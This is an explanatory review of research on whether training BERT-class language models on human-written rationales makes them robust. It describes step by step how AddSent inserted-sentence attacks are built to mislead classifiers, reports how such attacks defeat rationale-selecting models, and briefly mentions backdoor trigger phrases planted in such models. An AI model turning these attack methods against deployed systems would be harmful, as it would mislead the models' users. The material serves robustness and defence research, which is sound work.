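# Does training language models on human-written rationales make them more robust?

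## What are human rationales, and why might training on them make a model robust?

In machine learning for text, a human rationale is a person's justification for a label. Someone who labels a film review "negative" can also underline the phrases that led them to that label, or write a sentence explaining it. Ordinary supervised training uses only the label. Since 2007, researchers have also trained models on rationales, at first to improve accuracy with fewer labelled examples, and later in the hope that a model that has learned the reasons for an answer will be harder to mislead. Experiments testing this idea have had mixed results. Most of the direct tests date from 2022 and 2023 and used models with under a billion parameters.

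### Marked words and written explanations

An extractive rationale consists of the words or sentences of the input that an annotator marked as the reason for the label. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check short claims against Wikipedia and record the sentences that decided each case. One claim was "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." It was labeled "supported" based on two sentences from different articles, both of which are needed to support the claim. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other identifies that county as the country's most populous.

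A free-text rationale is an explanation in the annotator's own words. *e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) contains such explanations for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another (the hypothesis). In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the annotator wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The link between holding a stick and using hands appears in neither sentence, so highlighting words could not have supplied it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, describes the main use of free text as giving reasons that lie outside the input.

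Most of the experiments draw on five datasets. The SQuAD count comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), and the other counts come from Wiegreffe and Marasović.

| Dataset | Task | Human rationale | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Check a claim against Wikipedia text | Marked sentences | About 136,000 claims with evidence |
| MultiRC | Judge answers to questions that need several sentences of a passage | Marked sentences | 5,825 |
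| SQuAD | Find the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question | None; experimenters substitute the sentence holding the answer | 107,785 questions |
| e-SNLI | NLI | Marked words and a written explanation | About 569,000 pairs |
| ECQA | Multiple-choice commonsense questions | Written explanation | 10,962 |

### Three ways to train on them

A select-then-predict model splits the work between two networks. The rationalizer reads the whole input and outputs a 0 or a 1 for each word or sentence; the predictor receives only the parts with a 1 and outputs the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained both parts without any human marks, requiring only that the selection be short and sufficient for the label. Where human marks exist, an extra loss can penalise the rationalizer for departing from them, which is one form of rationale supervision.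 Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, minimise

CE(ŷ, y) + λ₁ · CE(r̂, r) + λ₂ · ‖r̂‖

Here y is the correct label and r the reference marking, and ŷ and r̂ are the model's versions of them. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability, and the last term penalizes longer selections. This design could make the model more robust because text that the rationalizer leaves out cannot reach the predictor. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) describe this as shielding the predictor.

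Alternatively, one can train a full-context model, an ordinary classifier that reads the whole input, with an added loss on how much each part of the input counts. Attention regularization pushes the model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the internal representation, toward the words annotators marked. Other versions act on attributions, which are scores for how strongly each input feature affects the output. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. An annotator supplies a mask of features that should not matter, the reverse of a highlight, and the loss adds the squared gradient at every masked feature. Rewarding large gradients on relevant features would have been awkward, because a model that already predicts with high confidence can have a near-zero gradient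 on a good reason, and nobody knows beforehand how large the gradient should be.

Self-rationalization trains one model to output both a label and a free-text rationale. Camburu and colleagues used a weighted sum of the two losses, α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation), and α = 0.6 worked best for them. Their model outputs the label first, so it doesn't use the explanation to compute the label. It still reads the whole input, and training on explanations can improve its label predictions only through the weights that the two tasks share.

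### Three things called robustness

An inserted-text attack adds words or sentences that leave the correct label unchanged but may change the model's answer. For example, Chen and colleagues add "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage that supports the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married." A model that resists inserted text still answers "supported".

A spurious cue is a feature that goes with a label in the training set without being a reason for it. In SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that e-SNLI is built on, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradicting hypotheses, and a model that never sees the premise can get 67% of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues took that result, from earlier work, as their starting point. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Alexis Ross (not the Andrew Ross of the 2017 paper), Peters and Marasović (2022)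 measure reliance on such cues by scoring models on test items where the cues point to the wrong answer. They also report the gap between scores on those items and on items where the cues point to the right answer.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source or with different patterns than the training data, such as an NLI set that someone else wrote from other texts. Spurious cues are only one of many possible causes of failure on such data; unfamiliar vocabulary is another. The categories overlap. For example, HANS, a set of NLI pairs that experts designed with misleading surface similarities between premise and hypothesis, uses out-of-distribution data to test for spurious cues. But a gain on one kind of test is weak evidence about the others, because a model could ignore every inserted sentence and still answer "contradiction" whenever the word "nobody" appears.

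### Building an AddSent attack

The best-known inserted-text attack is AddSent, which Jia and Liang built for SQuAD and Zhang and colleagues adapted to FEVER and MultiRC. In one FEVER example, the claim is "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000." The claim is false because the document says that eleven football players founded the club in 1900.

1. Change the names and numbers. A program replaces each one with its nearest neighbour in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words of similar use lie close together, and flips nouns and adjectives to their antonyms. The claim becomes "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998." If nothing can change, the program skips the example.
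2. Turn the result into a statement. This claim is one already. For questions, about 50 hand-written grammar rules do the job with the help of a fake answer of the right type. The SQuAD question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" ends up as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
3. Insert the statement into the document. Here it lands at a random point, between a sentence about recent titles and one about local rivalries.

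The correct label is unchanged, since another club's founding date has no bearing on Bayern. But the new sentence shares the claim's phrasing, and its year is closer to the claim's 2000 than the true year is. It exploits a weakness that Jia and Liang call overstability, in which the model fails to detect that a small change of wording has changed what a sentence is about.

Their original version instead always put the sentence at the end of the paragraph, and crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer. It then tried every remaining sentence on the model and kept the most damaging one. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random. Such fixed patterns make the attack easy to learn, so *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) varies both the sentence's position and the fake answers when it generates attacked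 examples for training.

Across sixteen systems from 2017, AddSent cut the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points on AddOneSent. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack still lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained language models, by roughly 6 to 24 points.

Results of this kind consist of two numbers, the attacked score and the drop, which is the clean score minus the attacked score. Either one alone can mislead. A hypothetical classifier A scores 90 on clean inputs and 75 under attack, a drop of 15. Model B scores 72 and 68, so its drop is only 4, yet it answers fewer attacked inputs correctly than A does. A model that gave the same answer to everything would have no drop at all on a test with a fixed set of labels. Model C scores 96 and 80, so its attacked score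 is 5 points higher than A's, but its drop is 16. C is more accurate than A on both clean and attacked inputs but no better at resisting inserted text. Among the sixteen systems that Jia and Liang attacked, a logistic regression had the smallest drop, 27.2 points, and also the lowest attacked score, 23.2.

### Why anyone expected a benefit

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced rationales in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* as a shortcut for solving what they called the credit assignment problem. Any of a document's thousands of features could account for its label, and a learning algorithm needs many examples to work out which ones did. Someone who has just labelled the document already knows which parts led them to the label and can mark them.

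Their method made copies of each film review with one marked phrase deleted. It then required a support vector machine, a linear classifier, to classify the copy less confidently than the original. For a positive review x with copy v, the weights w had to satisfy w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is a chosen margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and marking only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. Labelling and marking together took most annotators about twice as long as labelling alone. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the results show that rationales can help a model learn, but not that they make it robust.

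Ross and colleagues made the connection to robustness in 2017. They built a toy image dataset in which two unrelated rules each predicted the class perfectly: the four corner pixels match, or the three pixels at the top middle all differ. Both rules fit the labels equally well, but the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers penalized its gradients with respect to the corner pixels, it learned the other rule.

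They then planted a spurious cue in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by adding a grey patch whose shade encoded the digit during training but was random in the test. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. Penalizing the network for relying on the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level it reached on the ordinary digits. This is strong early evidence, but the experimenters knew exactly where the misleading feature was because they had put it there. An annotator who highlights evidence in a review doesn't have a list of the features that could mislead a model.

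The argument that free-text rationales improve robustness rests on an experiment by Camburu and colleagues (2018). They trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the first 100 test items, the networks got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations. Since spurious cues in the hypothesis are often enough to predict the label but rarely enough to explain it, a model that learns to explain correctly should have to learn something better than those cues.

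*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with human-marked rationales into one format, including FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI. It distinguished plausible rationales, which agree with what people mark, from faithful ones, which the model actually relied on. Several of the later robustness experiments use ERASER's versions of the datasets.

### What the argument takes for granted

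Several decision rules can fit the same labels. Rationales identify the features that matter, so training on them should steer the model to a rule that uses those features and ignores the rest. This argument is sensible, but it relies on assumptions that real annotations only partly satisfy.

The highlighted words have to contain the reason for the label, and sometimes they can't. In a dataset of personal attacks in online comments, a comment is harmless because it contains no abuse, and as Wiegreffe and Marasović point out, annotators can't highlight something that isn't there. Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a similar problem, because annotators could highlight only the hypothesis, while neutrality is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

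Training a model to ignore unmarked text also requires that text to be dispensable. In Thorne and colleagues' FEVER dataset, ordinary annotators found only about 72% of the evidence sentences that expert annotators found when they searched without a time limit, so the marks miss a good deal of valid evidence. In an earlier test on their film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained only on everything else. This suggests a problem for select-then-predict models, whose predictor sees only the selected text.

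For training on rationales to make a model robust, learning to agree with human marks must also change how the model reaches its label. DeYoung and colleagues trained select-then-predict models with and without human marks. On FEVER, the marks raised agreement with annotators from 0.000 to 0.234 (token-level F1), but the label score barely changed, from 0.718 to 0.719. Free-text explanations can be tied even less closely to the label. The self-rationalizing model of Camburu and colleagues was about as accurate as the same network without explanations (83.96% against 84.01%), but when its label was right, its explanation was correct only about 35% of the time, so the network could evidently get the label without the reason.

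Probably the most serious difficulty with inserted text is that the human marks come from ordinary documents, unless the experimenter adds attacks to the training set. A rationalizer trained on these marks can learn that sentences sharing names, dates and phrasing with the claim tend to be evidence. This rule works well on clean text, but AddSent creates sentences that fit it. For example, a Wikipedia article on Bayern Munich seldom gives the founding years of other clubs, so a model trained on human marks has little chance to learn not to select "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998".

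## Does training a model to select human-marked passages help it ignore inserted sentences?

In 2022, Chen and colleagues trained select-then-predict models with and without human-marked evidence, inserted misleading sentences into the test passages, and compared how much accuracy each model lost. The models trained on human marks lost more, and the researchers concluded that training on the marks does not improve robustness. But those models had also started with higher accuracy on clean text, and under attack they were about as accurate as the models trained without marks.

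### How the models choose what to read

All the models use BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. The select-then-predict models contain two copies, one as the rationalizer and one as the predictor. They select whole sentences on FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, and individual words on beer and hotel reviews. Later research on this design has often used networks of similar size or smaller. For example, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) uses BERT-base and GRUs, an older and smaller kind of network.

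The main model is the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Paranjape and colleagues introduced in 2020. It learns to select text without human marks. On FEVER it works as follows:

1. The rationalizer reads the claim and the passage and gives every sentence a probability of selection.
2. During training, it draws a random mask z from these probabilities. The mask has values between 0 and 1 instead of strict zeros and ones, because training has to measure how a small change in each value would change the loss.
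3. The predictor reads the masked passage and outputs a label.
4. At test time there is no random draw. The model keeps a fixed share π of the sentences, those with the highest scores, and hides the rest from the predictor.

Training minimises

E[−log p(y | z ⊙ x)] + β · KL[p(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

Here y is the correct label and z ⊙ x is the passage with the mask applied. The first term is the predictor's loss, averaged over random masks. The KL term measures how far the selection probabilities are from a default of π for every sentence, and β sets its weight. On FEVER, π is 0.4, so a sentence with a selection probability of 0.4 adds nothing to the KL term, while 0.9 adds about 0.55 and 0.1 adds about 0.23. A strong preference for one sentence lowers the total loss only if it reduces the predictor's loss by more than it raises the weighted KL term.

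VIB-sup is the same model with human marks. It adds a third term:

γ · Σₜ −z*ₜ · log p(zₜ | x)

The value z*ₜ is 1 if annotators marked sentence t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a weight. A marked sentence adds 0.69 to the sum when its selection probability is 0.5 but only 0.11 when it is 0.9, so training pushes the probability up. An unmarked sentence adds nothing, so the term does not penalize selecting it. A full cross-entropy loss would penalize selecting unmarked sentences, but only the kinds found in clean passages, because none of these models saw an attack during training.

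Selecting a fixed share π of the sentences leaves further room for inserted text. With π = 0.4, the model passes four sentences of a ten-sentence passage to the predictor, even if annotators marked only one. VIB and VIB-sup select the same amount of text, so training on human marks can change which sentences are selected but not how many.

SPECTRA (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) also learns without human marks but replaces the random draw with an optimisation problem. It scores every sentence or word and finds the highest-scoring mask within a fixed budget, so the same input always produces the same selection during both training and testing.

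For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a full-context model (FC) with a single BERT. A variant trained with human marks (FC-sup) adds an output layer that predicts which sentences annotators marked. Both predictions share one encoder, but the label prediction still draws on the whole passage, so an inserted sentence can affect the answer even if FC-sup doesn't mark it as evidence.

### Three attacks and two measures of selection

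The researchers limited themselves to attacks that add text, since a rationalizer can only leave things out. If someone rewrote the evidence itself, a perfect selection would still hand the predictor a changed sentence to interpret. They also excluded attacks that use a model's gradients to search for the most damaging words, expecting these to break every model. The results therefore cover fixed, fairly simple insertions:

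- AddText-Rand inserts a random string of words from the task's vocabulary.
- AddText-Wiki inserts a random sentence from Wikipedia.
- AddText-Adv inserts a sentence that resembles the question or claim. For FEVER and MultiRC, a program swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms. For SQuAD, the researchers reused Jia and Liang's AddOneSent sentences. The reviews have no question to imitate, so a template produces a sentence with the opposite sentiment about something else, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review.

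Inserting random words or random Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points, even for the full-context models. All the attacked scores below come from AddText-Adv and are averages of two runs, one with the sentence at the start of the text and one with it at the end.

To see what the rationalizer does under attack, Chen and colleagues used two measures. Gold rationale F1 (GR) compares the selection z with the human marks z*:

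GR = 2 · |z ∩ z*| / (|z| + |z*|)

Attack capture rate (AR) is the fraction of the inserted text that ends up in the selection, averaged over the test set:

AR = average of |selected attack text| / |attack text|

When the model selects whole sentences, AR is how often it selects the attack sentence. A model that ignored every attack would have an AR of 0.

GR alone can miss a successful attack. Suppose annotators marked two sentences and the model selects four, including both of those. Its GR is 2 · 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. If the attack sentence replaces one of the two unmarked sentences in that selection, GR is still 0.67, even though the predictor now receives the attack sentence. Earlier work compared rationale models mainly on task accuracy and agreement with human marks, so it would not have detected this failure. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*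 (2024) adopted both measures and added others, including the overlap between a model's selections before and after an attack.

### Selection without human marks

The table shows clean score → attacked score, with the drop in brackets. SQuAD scores are F1 and the rest are accuracy. Some drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown because of rounding.

| Task | FC | VIB | SPECTRA | FC-sup | VIB-sup |
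|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) | 91.9 → 77.1 (14.8) | 90.2 → 81.4 (8.8) |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) | 71.5 → 64.0 (7.5) | 68.7 → 63.7 (5.0) |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) | 87.0 → 57.3 (29.7) | 86.5 → 56.5 (30.0) |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) | – | – |
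| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) | – | – |

Chen and colleagues compare how much scores drop under attack and find select-then-predict models generally more robust than full-context (FC) models on four of the five tasks, all except hotel reviews. The scores under attack are less favourable to select-then-predict models. VIB clearly beats FC on FEVER and on the beer reviews, where FC scores 59.5 under attack, below the 68.9 from always giving the more common label. On SQuAD, VIB's score drops less than FC's but is still lower under attack, at 56.5 against 59.1.

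On MultiRC, all five models score between 63.0 and 64.0 under attack, so differences in how far their scores drop mostly reflect how well each model did on clean text. SPECTRA has the smallest drop in the whole table, 0.5 points, but also the lowest clean score on MultiRC.

### What the human marks changed

Inserted sentences lowered VIB's scores more when it was also trained on human marks. The drop rose from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence that simply training a model on human rationales is risky, because the model may overfit to the marks.

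The attacked scores hardly changed, however. They were 82.6 without marks and 81.4 with them on FEVER, 63.6 and 63.7 on MultiRC, and 56.5 for both models on SQuAD. The higher clean score accounts for the entire increase in the drop on MultiRC and SQuAD, and for 2.4 of the 3.6 points on FEVER. The other 1.2 points come from lower attacked accuracy, but the researchers report one score per model without any spread over repeated training runs, so a gap that small could be noise.

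The source of the clean gain is clearest on SQuAD, where the model must copy the answer out of the paragraph and so cannot get it right if its rationalizer leaves out the sentence with the answer. Supervision raised GR on SQuAD from 86.2 to 99.5 and the clean score from 77.1 to 86.5. (The reported share for SQuAD, π = 0.7, is hard to reconcile with a GR of 99.5, because keeping 70% of a typical paragraph would select several sentences besides the one with the answer and make GR far lower.) Under attack, VIB-sup still almost always selected the right sentence, with a GR of 97.8, but its score fell to that of VIB.

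The drop does support the claim that an attacker can lower VIB-sup's score more than VIB's, even after allowing for VIB-sup's higher starting score. Under attack, VIB lost 5.9% of its clean score on FEVER and VIB-sup lost 9.8%. The losses were 2.8% and 7.3% on MultiRC, and 27% and 35% on SQuAD.

Anyone choosing between the models would care more about the attacked score. On MultiRC and SQuAD, VIB-sup is at least as accurate as VIB whatever share of the inputs is attacked. On FEVER, it scores 2.4 points higher than VIB on clean inputs and 1.2 points lower on attacked ones, so it is more accurate overall when fewer than two thirds of the inputs are attacked. The experiment therefore shows that human marks didn't bring the expected improvement on attacked questions, but not that they made the model much worse at answering them.

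Training with human marks didn't help the full-context model much either. With inserted sentences, its score fell from 77.9 to 77.1 on FEVER and from 59.1 to 57.3 on SQuAD, but rose from 63.0 to 64.0 on MultiRC.

### Which sentences got through

For FEVER, Chen and colleagues sorted the attacked examples by whether the rationalizer selected the gold (human-marked) sentence and whether it selected the attack sentence. In this analysis, the attack sentence is always at the start of the passage.

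| Selected | VIB: share | VIB: accuracy | VIB-sup: share | VIB-sup: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and attack | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
| Gold only | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
| Attack only | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | 0% | 68.0 |

Weighting each group's accuracy by its share recovers the overall attacked scores:

- VIB: 0.34 × 83.3 + 0.32 × 91.1 + 0.22 × 73.6 + 0.12 × 77.7 = 83.0
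- VIB-sup: 0.77 × 85.5 + 0.11 × 92.4 + 0.12 × 74.1 = 84.9

Training on human marks made the model more likely to select the evidence, but also more likely to select the inserted attack sentence. VIB-sup selected the gold sentence in 88% of examples, against 66% for VIB, and the attack sentence in 88%, against 56%. On MultiRC, supervision also raised both GR on clean passages, from 15.8 to 36.1, and AR, from 35.8 to 58.7. One would expect this from a rationalizer that has learned to select sentences that resemble the claim or question.

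Even VIB was worse than chance at avoiding the inserted sentence. It selected that sentence 56% of the time on FEVER and 36% on MultiRC. Random selection would include it about 40% and 20% of the time, because those are the shares of the passage that the rationalizer keeps. VIB-sup's bias towards the inserted sentence was much stronger.

When the rationalizer left the attack out, VIB's accuracy was about 87% across the two groups, nearly the same as its clean score of 87.8%. In the two groups where the rationalizer included the attack, accuracy was about 80%, close to the full-context model's score under attack. Shielding the predictor can therefore help, but only when the rationalizer excludes the attack, which it did in 44% of examples for VIB and 12% for VIB-sup.

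VIB-sup didn't do far worse than VIB because it found the evidence more often, which made up for selecting the attack more often. If VIB had made VIB-sup's selections but kept its own accuracy in each group, it would still have scored 83.0. VIB-sup scored higher than that because it was slightly more accurate within the three groups that contain nearly all its examples. This calculation is only a rough guide, because passages where the model avoids the attack may also be easier in other ways.

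VIB-sup scores higher than VIB under attack in this breakdown (84.9 to 83.0) but lower in the main results (81.4 to 82.6), which average attacks at the start and at the end. If both sets of figures came from the same examples, the scores for attacks at the end would have to be 82.2 for VIB and 77.9 for VIB-sup. Attacks at the end would then be more damaging on FEVER, but the researchers found that attacks at the start were. The mismatch might arise because the breakdown appears to use the development set. Either way, the difference between the two models on FEVER is small, and it is uncertain which does better under attack.

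Selecting passages before predicting can also protect a model from attacks on its training data. In *Backdooring Rationalization* (2026), Kong, Jiang and colleagues found that select-then-predict models filtered out many simple planted trigger phrases, but an attack designed for these models succeeded.

### Word choice and position

Hotel reviews were the only task where selecting text first made the attack more damaging. The task is to judge cleanliness, and an attack sentence might read "My car is very filthy." VIB fell from 94.0 to 59.3, and SPECTRA fell from 94.5 to 51.3, which would be close to chance if both labels were equally common. The full-context model still scored 79.3. None of these models was trained on human-marked passages, because neither review dataset had any.

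Chen and colleagues traced the failure to single adjectives. With the template "My car is …", the VIB model for hotel reviews selected the adjective 98.5% of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", and 50% of the time when it was "old" or "new". On the beer reviews, where the task is to judge the drink's appearance, VIB selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. Adding a different sentence to the beer reviews, about how ugly or beautiful a carpet looked, lowered VIB's score from 93.8 to 83.1 and the full-context model's from 93.8 to 61.6. The beer model is evidently much better than the hotel model at leaving out adjectives that describe something else, but the researchers do not establish why.

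A rationalizer that selects single words can also remove the context that would have made the attack harmless. If it selects "filthy" but not "car", nothing in the predictor's input shows that "filthy" isn't about the room. The full-context model also receives "car", which may be why it was more robust to the attack.

AR understates this kind of damage because selecting one inserted word can be enough to reverse the answer. A model that selects only "filthy" from "My car is very filthy" captures one word in five, an AR of 20. The low ARs on the hotel reviews, 18.4 for VIB and 31.6 for SPECTRA, therefore don't rule out such damage.

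The effect of the attack also depended on its position. On SQuAD, an attack sentence at the end of the paragraph lowered VIB's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1, while one at the beginning lowered it to 40.9. The reported attacked score of 56.5 is the average of the two. On FEVER and MultiRC, AR fell for all the models as the attack moved toward the end of the passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rationalizer learns a bias toward certain positions from the training data, as earlier research had found in full-context models. The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article, for instance, often contains the evidence. A test that inserts the attack only at the end, as Jia and Liang's original did, could make such a model look much more robust than it is.

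### Teaching the rationalizer what to reject

Accuracy recovered whenever the rationalizer left out the attack, so Chen and colleagues tried to train it to do that directly. Their method, augmented rationale training (ART), inserts two random Wikipedia sentences at random places in each training passage and adds a loss that penalises the model for selecting them. ART needs no human marks, though the researchers also combined ART with training on human marks.

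The table again gives clean score → attacked score.

| Model | FEVER | FEVER with ART | MultiRC | MultiRC with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-sup | 91.9 → 77.1 | 91.8 → 78.7 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 69.3 → 64.8 |
| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 | 87.6 → 87.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 65.8 → 65.5 |
| VIB-sup | 90.2 → 81.4 | 90.0 → 86.1 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 70.3 → 65.7 |

On FEVER, ART raised the attacked score by 4.4 points for VIB and 4.7 for VIB-sup, while barely lowering their scores on clean text. After ART, the attack lowered VIB's score by only 0.6 points. The gains on MultiRC were about 2 points. FC-sup gained less, 1.6 points on FEVER and 0.8 on MultiRC, which makes sense because its label prediction can still use sentences it has learned not to mark. Its drop on MultiRC shrank from 7.5 points to 4.5, but mostly because its clean score fell.

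When the attack sentence came at the start of a FEVER passage, ART cut the share of examples in which VIB selected it from 56% to 9%, and the share for VIB-sup from 88% to 30%. Both models selected the gold sentence at least as often as before. VIB-sup still selected the attack sentence about three times as often as VIB. Its scores under attack were slightly lower than VIB's on FEVER and slightly higher on MultiRC, so human marks brought no clear gain under attack even when combined with ART.

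It is surprising that ART works this well, because a random Wikipedia sentence looks nothing like a distorted copy of the claim, and inserting one at test time barely affected the models before ART. The rationalizer may learn to detect sentences that don't belong with their neighbours, which would cover both kinds of insertion, but the researchers did not test this. As they point out, ART requires no knowledge of the particular AddText attack, but it does build in the assumption that the attack will be a foreign sentence added to an otherwise intact passage. They report ART results only for FEVER and MultiRC, so it is unknown whether it would have stopped the hotel model from selecting "filthy". Zhang and colleagues used a more targeted version of the same idea, inserting actual attacks during training and marking their words for rejection.

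## Does it work better to mark the inserted text itself?

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues inserted AddSent sentences into training passages and penalized select-then-predict models for selecting any inserted word. Across three datasets and two language models, the select-then-predict models scored 10.4 points higher under attack than full-context classifiers that had never seen an attack. About 8 of those points came from training on attacked examples, which full-context models can also do. The other 2.4 came with using a select-then-predict model and marking the inserted text. Training on human rationales without any attacks brought no consistent gain.

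### Two reference markings for one loss

The rationalizer in these models selects individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole sentences, and it can keep any share of the passage. The rationalizer and the predictor are separate copies of BERT-base or RoBERTa-large, with a combined 220 million or 708 million parameters, respectively. The claim or question always stays visible, so the rationalizer selects tokens only from the passage. As in VIB, the mask takes values between 0 and 1 during training. At test time, each value is either 0 or 1.

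In their three-part loss, Zhang and colleagues gave the label and the reference marking r a weight of 1 each and tried weights from 0 to 0.3 for the penalty on long selections. They then varied r:

- With human marks, r is 1 for the tokens that annotators marked and 0 for all others.
- With attack marks, r is 0 for the inserted tokens and 1 for everything else in the passage.

In the Bayern Munich example, the evidence is the sentence "FC Bayern was founded in 1900 by 11 football players." Human marks train the rationalizer to keep that sentence and drop the rest, including the sentences about cups and titles. Attack marks train it to drop only the inserted sentence, "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998," and keep everything else. Attack marks need no annotators, because the program that inserts the sentence can record its position.

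Both versions penalize the rationalizer for keeping a token whose r is 0, which VIB-sup's loss does not do, but this affects inserted sentences only if the training set contains some. The researchers therefore used human marks to train some models on clean passages alone and others on clean passages plus an attacked copy of every example.

The table shows clean accuracy → attacked accuracy. The FEVER models trained on a quarter of the usual training set.

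| Model and training | BERT, MultiRC | BERT, FEVER | RoBERTa, MultiRC | RoBERTa, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context, clean data | 68.6 → 62.6 | 88.2 → 78.9 | 82.6 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 83.0 |
| Full-context, one attacked copy per example | 67.3 → 61.6 | 88.5 → 84.8 | 84.4 → 82.9 | 93.2 → 92.7 |
| Full-context, ten attacked copies | 66.2 → 65.9 | 86.3 → 84.5 | 83.5 → 82.1 | 93.5 → 93.2 |
| Select-then-predict, clean data, human marks | 70.0 → 64.4 | 88.0 → 76.7 | 84.0 → 74.9 | 94.1 → 85.7 |
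| Select-then-predict, one attacked copy, human marks | 70.5 → 69.4 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 85.0 → 82.5 | 93.4 → 93.4 |
| Select-then-predict, one attacked copy, attack marks | 69.6 → 66.2 | 87.1 → 87.7 | 85.2 → 85.1 | 93.4 → 93.4 |

### Why human marks let the attack through

Models trained with human marks and no attacks were more accurate under attack than the ordinary classifier in two cases (64.4 against 62.6 and 85.7 against 83.0) and less accurate in the other two (76.7 against 78.9 and 74.9 against 76.5). On average, they were 0.2 points more accurate. Human marks helped BERT on MultiRC and RoBERTa on FEVER but hurt BERT on FEVER and RoBERTa on MultiRC, with no consistent pattern by dataset or language model. Zhang and colleagues trained each model once, so some of these differences could be noise.

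The next table shows why the benefit was so small. It gives the percentage of attack tokens that the rationalizer kept, then the percentage of all other tokens it kept.

| Training | BERT, MultiRC | BERT, FEVER | RoBERTa, MultiRC | RoBERTa, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, human marks | 87.5 / 8.2 | 66.7 / 17.8 | 92.4 / 12.6 | 60.0 / 12.2 |
| Attacked copies, human marks | 9.5 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.4 | 32.1 / 15.6 | 0.1 / 23.0 |
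| Attacked copies, attack marks | 1.4 / 98.4 | 0.2 / 96.7 | 6.0 / 96.7 | 0.9 / 95.8 |

After training on clean passages with human marks, the rationalizer discarded more than four fifths of the ordinary text but kept 60.0 to 92.4% of the attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the AddSent sentence's resemblance to the marked evidence, since both tend to share the claim's wording. The Bayern evidence and the sentence about the other club both contain "was founded in" and a year, and only the club's name shows which one is relevant.

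If this explanation is right, more careful highlighting of clean text would not help. In the Bayern example, the annotators correctly marked the sentence that settles the claim. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, for instance by inserting sentences with more or less of the claim's wording. But Chen and colleagues' results fit it, since human marks also made their rationalizer select the attack sentence more often.

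The rationalizer can learn to tell evidence from inserted sentences. When the training set included attacked copies, human marks reduced the share of attack tokens kept on FEVER to 0.5% for BERT and 0.1% for RoBERTa. Annotators had never marked the inserted sentences, so these had r = 0 and gave the rationalizer examples of sentences that resemble the claim but aren't evidence.

### What attacked training examples add

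Full-context models also benefited from training on attacked examples. Adding one attacked copy of each example raised BERT's score under attack by 5.9 points on FEVER and 17.6 on SQuAD, but lowered it by 1.0 on MultiRC. RoBERTa's score under attack rose by 6.4 to 9.7 points across the three datasets. Using ten copies instead of one gave a sizable gain only for BERT on MultiRC.

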